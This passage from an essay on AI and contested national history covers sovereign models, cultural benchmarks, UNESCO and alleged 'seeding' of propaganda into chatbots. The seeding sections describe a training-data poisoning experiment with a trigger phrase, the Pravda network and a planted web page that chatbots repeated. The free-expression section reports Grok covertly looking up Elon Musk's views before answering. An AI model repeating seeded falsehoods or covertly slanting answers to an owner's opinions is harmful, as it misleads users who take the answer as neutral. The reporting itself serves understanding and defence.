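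The truth-seeking principle is hard to fault for settled facts, and its instruction about uncertainty would also be reasonable for many contested accounts. But the order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the president's own side. Four months earlier, Trump had signed another order to remove "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian museums, and in January he had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America. A company seeking federal contracts could infer from these orders which account of American history the administration preferred.

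A purchasing rule is still much milder than a ban, because companies can decline to sell to the government and other customers can buy whatever they like. But the rule could affect those customers too if a supplier found it cheaper to change its main model than to maintain a separate version for officials.

### National models

*Sovereign AI* is a country's effort to build or control its own AI models, often partly so that they represent its language and culture. In *소버린 AI의 빈칸, 문화* (2026) ("Culture, the blank space in sovereign AI"), the Korean AI educator Lee Ae-jin gives several examples. Britain has created a £500 million fund, Chile is developing an open model that reflects Latin American languages and cultures, and Taiwan is supporting domestic models. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom has built a model with 519 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as part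 of a government programme. One of its stated aims is to reflect the Korean language and culture in depth.

Lee complains that the debate is mostly about chips, budgets and electricity. The South Korean government is preparing a Korean-language test for its national models, but its published material seems to focus on skills such as spelling and dialect. The test has no separate score for cultural understanding, and the government hasn't settled what counts as Korean culture or who should set the standard. It could therefore spend a great deal on having Korea represented properly without finding out whether it had succeeded.

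The evidence that domestic models know their own country better is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CroissantLLM scored poorly in French but beat a general model of the same size, which suggests that local training text helps. A larger foreign model can still outscore a domestic one. On the Chinese questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro, even though Chinese was one of Gemini's weakest languages.

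Lee cites similar results for Korea. In the KULTURE Bench study, even the best model specialised in Korean answered only about 69% of questions about idioms correctly, and no model reached 46% on poetry. In Camellia, a study of cultural bias in nine Asian languages, the multilingual model that adapted best to Korean contexts was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This shows that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to what its model has learned, though not that Qwen knows Korea better than Korean models do.

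A fair test would give national and foreign models the same unpublished questions, written by people from several parts of the country. It would compare models of similar size to show whether local training works. It would also compare each national model with the best foreign one, because users can choose either. A national model could do well against foreign models of its size and still do worse than the best one.

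Besides accuracy, officials may want a domestic AI model because a foreign government can't switch it off. It may also be easier to get an answer from a company in Seoul than from one in San Francisco. Naver, a South Korean company, acted quickly after its AI search service presented Japan's claim to Dokdo as fact, though the error shows that domestic companies can make such mistakes too.

National models risk taking their own country's side in disputes. A government that pays for a model may expect it to give the official account, and the Korean model Bllossom already tended to favour Korea in disputes involving the country. Its developers may not have intended this, since training on Korean text could have the same effect. A model that is better on everyday Korean culture, such as breakfast foods, can therefore still be worse on disputed history, such as that of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo.

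A foreign government can also find bias in an ordinary technical choice. According to a commentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), the Japanese government has spent 4.4 billion yen on Gennai, an AI system for civil servants. CCTV objects that the system's collection of text starts in May 1947, when Japan's postwar constitution took effect. It calls this historical revisionism because the collection leaves out records of the invasion of China and Japan's surrender. The start date may instead have been chosen because Japan's first parliament under that constitution also met that month, and civil servants mostly need the laws and debates that followed. The missing records would matter much more in a model meant to teach history.

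Governments can help improve AI models without building their own. South Korea's National Gugak Center, which preserves traditional music, is labelling its recordings by genre, instruments, rhythm and technique. It plans to release them for AI training through a public data portal in December 2026. Any developer could use them, so a foreign chatbot might improve as much as a Korean one. Specialists choose the labels, and other musicians can inspect the data and object.

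Some errors also depend on how people use a model. In September 2026 a screen at a Korean tourist complex showed Chinese-style clothes with the caption "HANBOK", the name for traditional Korean dress. The operator blamed a display error during a trial run, while critics online suspected it of using unchecked AI material. The cause is unclear. Either way, somebody familiar with hanbok could have caught the mistake before the public saw it.

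### Shared tests and international texts

Countries can also test models together. In late 2024 Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, organised a test with 54 participants from nine Asian countries, including China, Japan and South Korea. Local experts first described stereotypes that mattered in their societies. Participants then tried to get four models to give biased answers, in English and in their own languages, without technical tricks. The largest number of successful attempts involved gender, followed by race and religion, and then by regional and national identity.

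This arrangement lets people from each country judge answers about their own society. It also avoids the hardest disagreements, since Japanese and Korean participants could each look for stereotypes about their own country without having to agree on who owns a group of islets. The method would be less useful for contested history, where both teams would be judging the same answer. It also shares the weakness of other small panels, with 54 people across nine countries, or about six per country.

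In 2021, all 193 countries then in UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which sets out general principles. It recommends that governments examine how tools such as automatic translation and voice assistants affect language and expression, including the risk that endangered languages and local dialects disappear. This covers small communities whose languages models handle badly, as well as national complaints about a word. But the recommendation isn't binding and contains no procedure for deciding whether a particular answer is wrong.

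UNESCO can speak plainly about AI errors when the historical facts are settled. Its 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust warned that ChatGPT had invented mass drownings of Jews by the Nazis. Even fabrications that make the crimes sound worse can help Holocaust deniers, who can use a false story to cast doubt on true ones.

Disputes between member states are much harder for UNESCO to handle. In 2015 it added Chinese documents about the Nanjing Massacre to its Memory of the World register. Japanese troops killed large numbers of civilians and prisoners in the massacre, in 1937 and 1938. Japan protested against the listing and withheld its payments to UNESCO for much of the following year. In 2021 UNESCO changed the register's rules so that member states could contest a nomination. If UNESCO kept a list of correct answers for chatbots, governments would probably fight over those entries too.

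### Seeding

*Seeding* means publishing or supplying text to change what AI models later say. In October 2026 Chinese state media accused the Japanese right of doing this with the history of the Second World War. The accusation grew out of reports on a different subject.

Between November 2024 and November 2025, a client on CrowdWorks, a Japanese job site, posted at least 14 advertisements seeking people to make videos that criticised China or praised Japan. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun investigated, and Peter Chai, a researcher at Waseda University, described its findings in Asia Times. Applicants had to "love Japan and dislike China". The client hired 31 people and paid 1,500 to 5,000 yen (about $10 to $32) for a script and 2,000 to 7,000 yen for editing. Topics included foreigners' admiration for Japanese technology and Chinese tourists who break rules and then suffer for it. CrowdWorks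 removed an advertisement on 3 December. Nobody had identified the people behind the jobs.

Asahi returned to the subject in May 2026 with an interview with a man in his twenties who had edited such videos, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan*. He said he had no ideology or grudge against foreigners. His instructions were to use real place names even in fictional stories, and to keep the sound clear because most viewers were elderly. Asahi described the business as a way to make money from views. Both accounts describe videos made for people to watch, and neither mentions wartime history or training AI models.

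In August, the Japanese-language website of China's People's Daily (2026) cited an Asahi investigation and an article by the Ministry of State Security. It described videos that called the Nanjing Massacre a lie and reported a price of 5,000 yen for 30 seconds. Its only warning about AI training was that models could learn from such material if it got into public databases.

Two months later, on 9 October, a reporter at a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing said that, according to disclosures, the Japanese right was continually supplying falsified history to major international AI models. Zhao Anqi (2026), writing for China Youth Daily, reports that the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the evidence of Japan's wartime crimes was overwhelming and undeniable. CCTV repeated the accusation on 13 October. It credited Asahi with the report about paid videos, but gave no source for the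 claim that the same people were putting false history into AI training data.

CCTV's examples don't establish seeding either. CCTV says some models called the fighting that began Japan's full-scale invasion in 1937 a "Japan-China military conflict" and played down the Nanjing Massacre as the "fall of Nanjing", but it doesn't name the models or give the questions. "Fall of Nanjing" would be a serious evasion in an answer about the massacre, but it is also an ordinary name for the capture of the city. Japanese books and websites have used mild wording about the war for decades, so a model could learn these phrases without anyone planting them.

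The massacre is a settled fact, and China is right to object when a model hides it, but that doesn't make Chinese state media a reliable source on who caused the error. The two accounts above describe anonymous clients and a business that made money from views, though a later Asahi article may support more of the accusation than they do.

The OECD monitor's AI-written entry, *Japanese Right-Wing Groups Use AI to Falsify Historical Videos Targeting China* (2026), describes the videos as "funded by significant government budgets". CCTV reports that Japan has budgeted more than 56 billion yen since 2015 for strategic communication abroad, but it doesn't show that any of this money paid for the videos. The entry may have combined separate accusations.

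#### Does seeding work?

Seeded text may enter a model's training data, or an AI search service may find it when a user asks a question.

Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media shows that text can change a model through training, but the researchers put the documents directly into the training data. Propaganda published online can change a model this way only if developers collect it, their filters keep it, and it isn't lost among trillions of other words.

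In an experiment from October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added 250 corrupted documents to the training text of several models. This made each model produce gibberish whenever a certain unusual phrase appeared in the prompt, and larger models didn't need more documents. The result suggests that seeding may be easy when, as in this experiment, no other text in the training data gives the phrase a different meaning. A seeder who wanted to change what a model says about Nanjing would have to compete with everything that historians, journalists and survivors have written about it.

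Search may offer an easier way to influence chatbots' answers. The Pravda network, a group of websites publishing millions of pro-Russian articles, has few human readers, and some researchers suspect that AI systems are its real audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year, another team tested four chatbots for a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

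The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed that the claims were true. In the other study, the chatbots cited the sites mostly when reliable sources had written little about the subject. The researchers concluded that these gaps explained the citations better than successful manipulation of the models did.

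In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little text it can take to fill such a gap. He wrote a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the claim, as there was no other page on the subject to contradict it.

Seeding is therefore likely to work best on obscure subjects. It would be hard to plant a denial of the Nanjing Massacre in a good model, but much easier to plant a false account of killings in a village that only two historians have studied. The communities that models have the least information about are the most exposed, and they have the fewest people to notice false accounts.

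#### Countermeasures

In response to the alleged Japanese campaign, Chinese experts interviewed by Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, proposed that countries that suffered in the war publish archives in many languages. They also want developers to trace where training text comes from and test their models for falsified history. Multilingual archives would help fill gaps, and any historian could check them. Tracing sources would make it easier to recognise when thousands of articles come from one network.

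Other proposals would give states more control. Liang Huaixin, a security researcher in Beijing, wants governments to supervise their own AI companies, and he wants an international consensus that models should hold correct values on history. He also suggests that Chinese institutions publish regular assessments of foreign models. These could be useful if they included the questions and full answers, so that others could repeat them. Requiring "correct values" would be much more dangerous, because a government could punish a company for an accurate answer that expressed the wrong attitude. The Chinese government already applies such a rule at home.

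VANK's multilingual podcasts and the Gugak Center's music data may also count as seeding under the definition above, though that doesn't make them wrong. The center puts its name on the recordings, says what they are for and lets others examine them, unlike anonymous clients who pay strangers for invented stories. Openness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a state can put its name on a falsehood, but it lets developers and readers take the source's interests into account.

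### The free-expression objection

Many of these measures worry defenders of free speech. Jacob Mchangama, founder of the research group The Future of Free Speech, argues that governments have discovered they can press companies to censor chatbots. One of his examples is a 2025 US Senate hearing where Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that models sometimes make things up, she replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day.

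Blackburn had good reason to be angry, because false stories like these can damage a person's reputation. But the remedy also deprived consumers of Gemma's accurate and harmless answers. A company that expects such demands may decide to avoid a whole subject. If that subject is a disputed territory or a massacre, users may learn nothing about it from the model, even though no official ordered the company to provide false answers.

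Although a chatbot has no right to free speech, its users have a right to seek and receive information. A Turkish student who wants to know why people criticise Atatürk has an interest in an honest answer. The objection to government control over chatbots' answers is strongest when a government is judging its own conduct or rules out one side of a contested account. Officials can use the same power to suppress accurate answers they dislike.

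Mchangama also counts public shaming among the ways officials try to shape AI answers. He mentions the Dutch data protection authority's warning before the 2025 election that chatbots gave unreliable and biased voting advice. This seems much less troubling than a ban, because the regulator gave voters its opinion and they could still use the chatbots. South Korea's correction contests and UNESCO's reports are mostly of this kind too. Criticism from a regulator can carry an implied threat, but governments would have few ways left to answer a false statement if they couldn't publicly call it false.

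People who want governments to act can reply that if governments leave matters to companies, someone at the company still shapes the answers. Newsday reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion before answering. In one case, a user asked about the conflict in the Middle East without mentioning Musk, and Grok looked up his views anyway, though no government had told it to. A user who saw only the final answer might have taken it for a neutral summary.

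This reply shows that an unregulated chatbot may not be neutral, but a ministry wouldn't necessarily do better. Someone who distrusts Grok can switch to Claude or Gemini, while a national rule can impose the same account on every service in the country. Switching helps a speaker of Lumasaba less, because perhaps no model knows much about her community. A government that paid for better Lumasaba text would give her more to choose from without restricting what anyone could say.

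Governments can also require companies to disclose their decisions without dictating what their models say. The American order on "woke AI" partly takes this approach by letting suppliers disclose a model's instructions, specifications or test results to show that they comply. If xAI had already been publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, outsiders might have noticed the edit about "white genocide" within hours, without any official having to rule on South African history.
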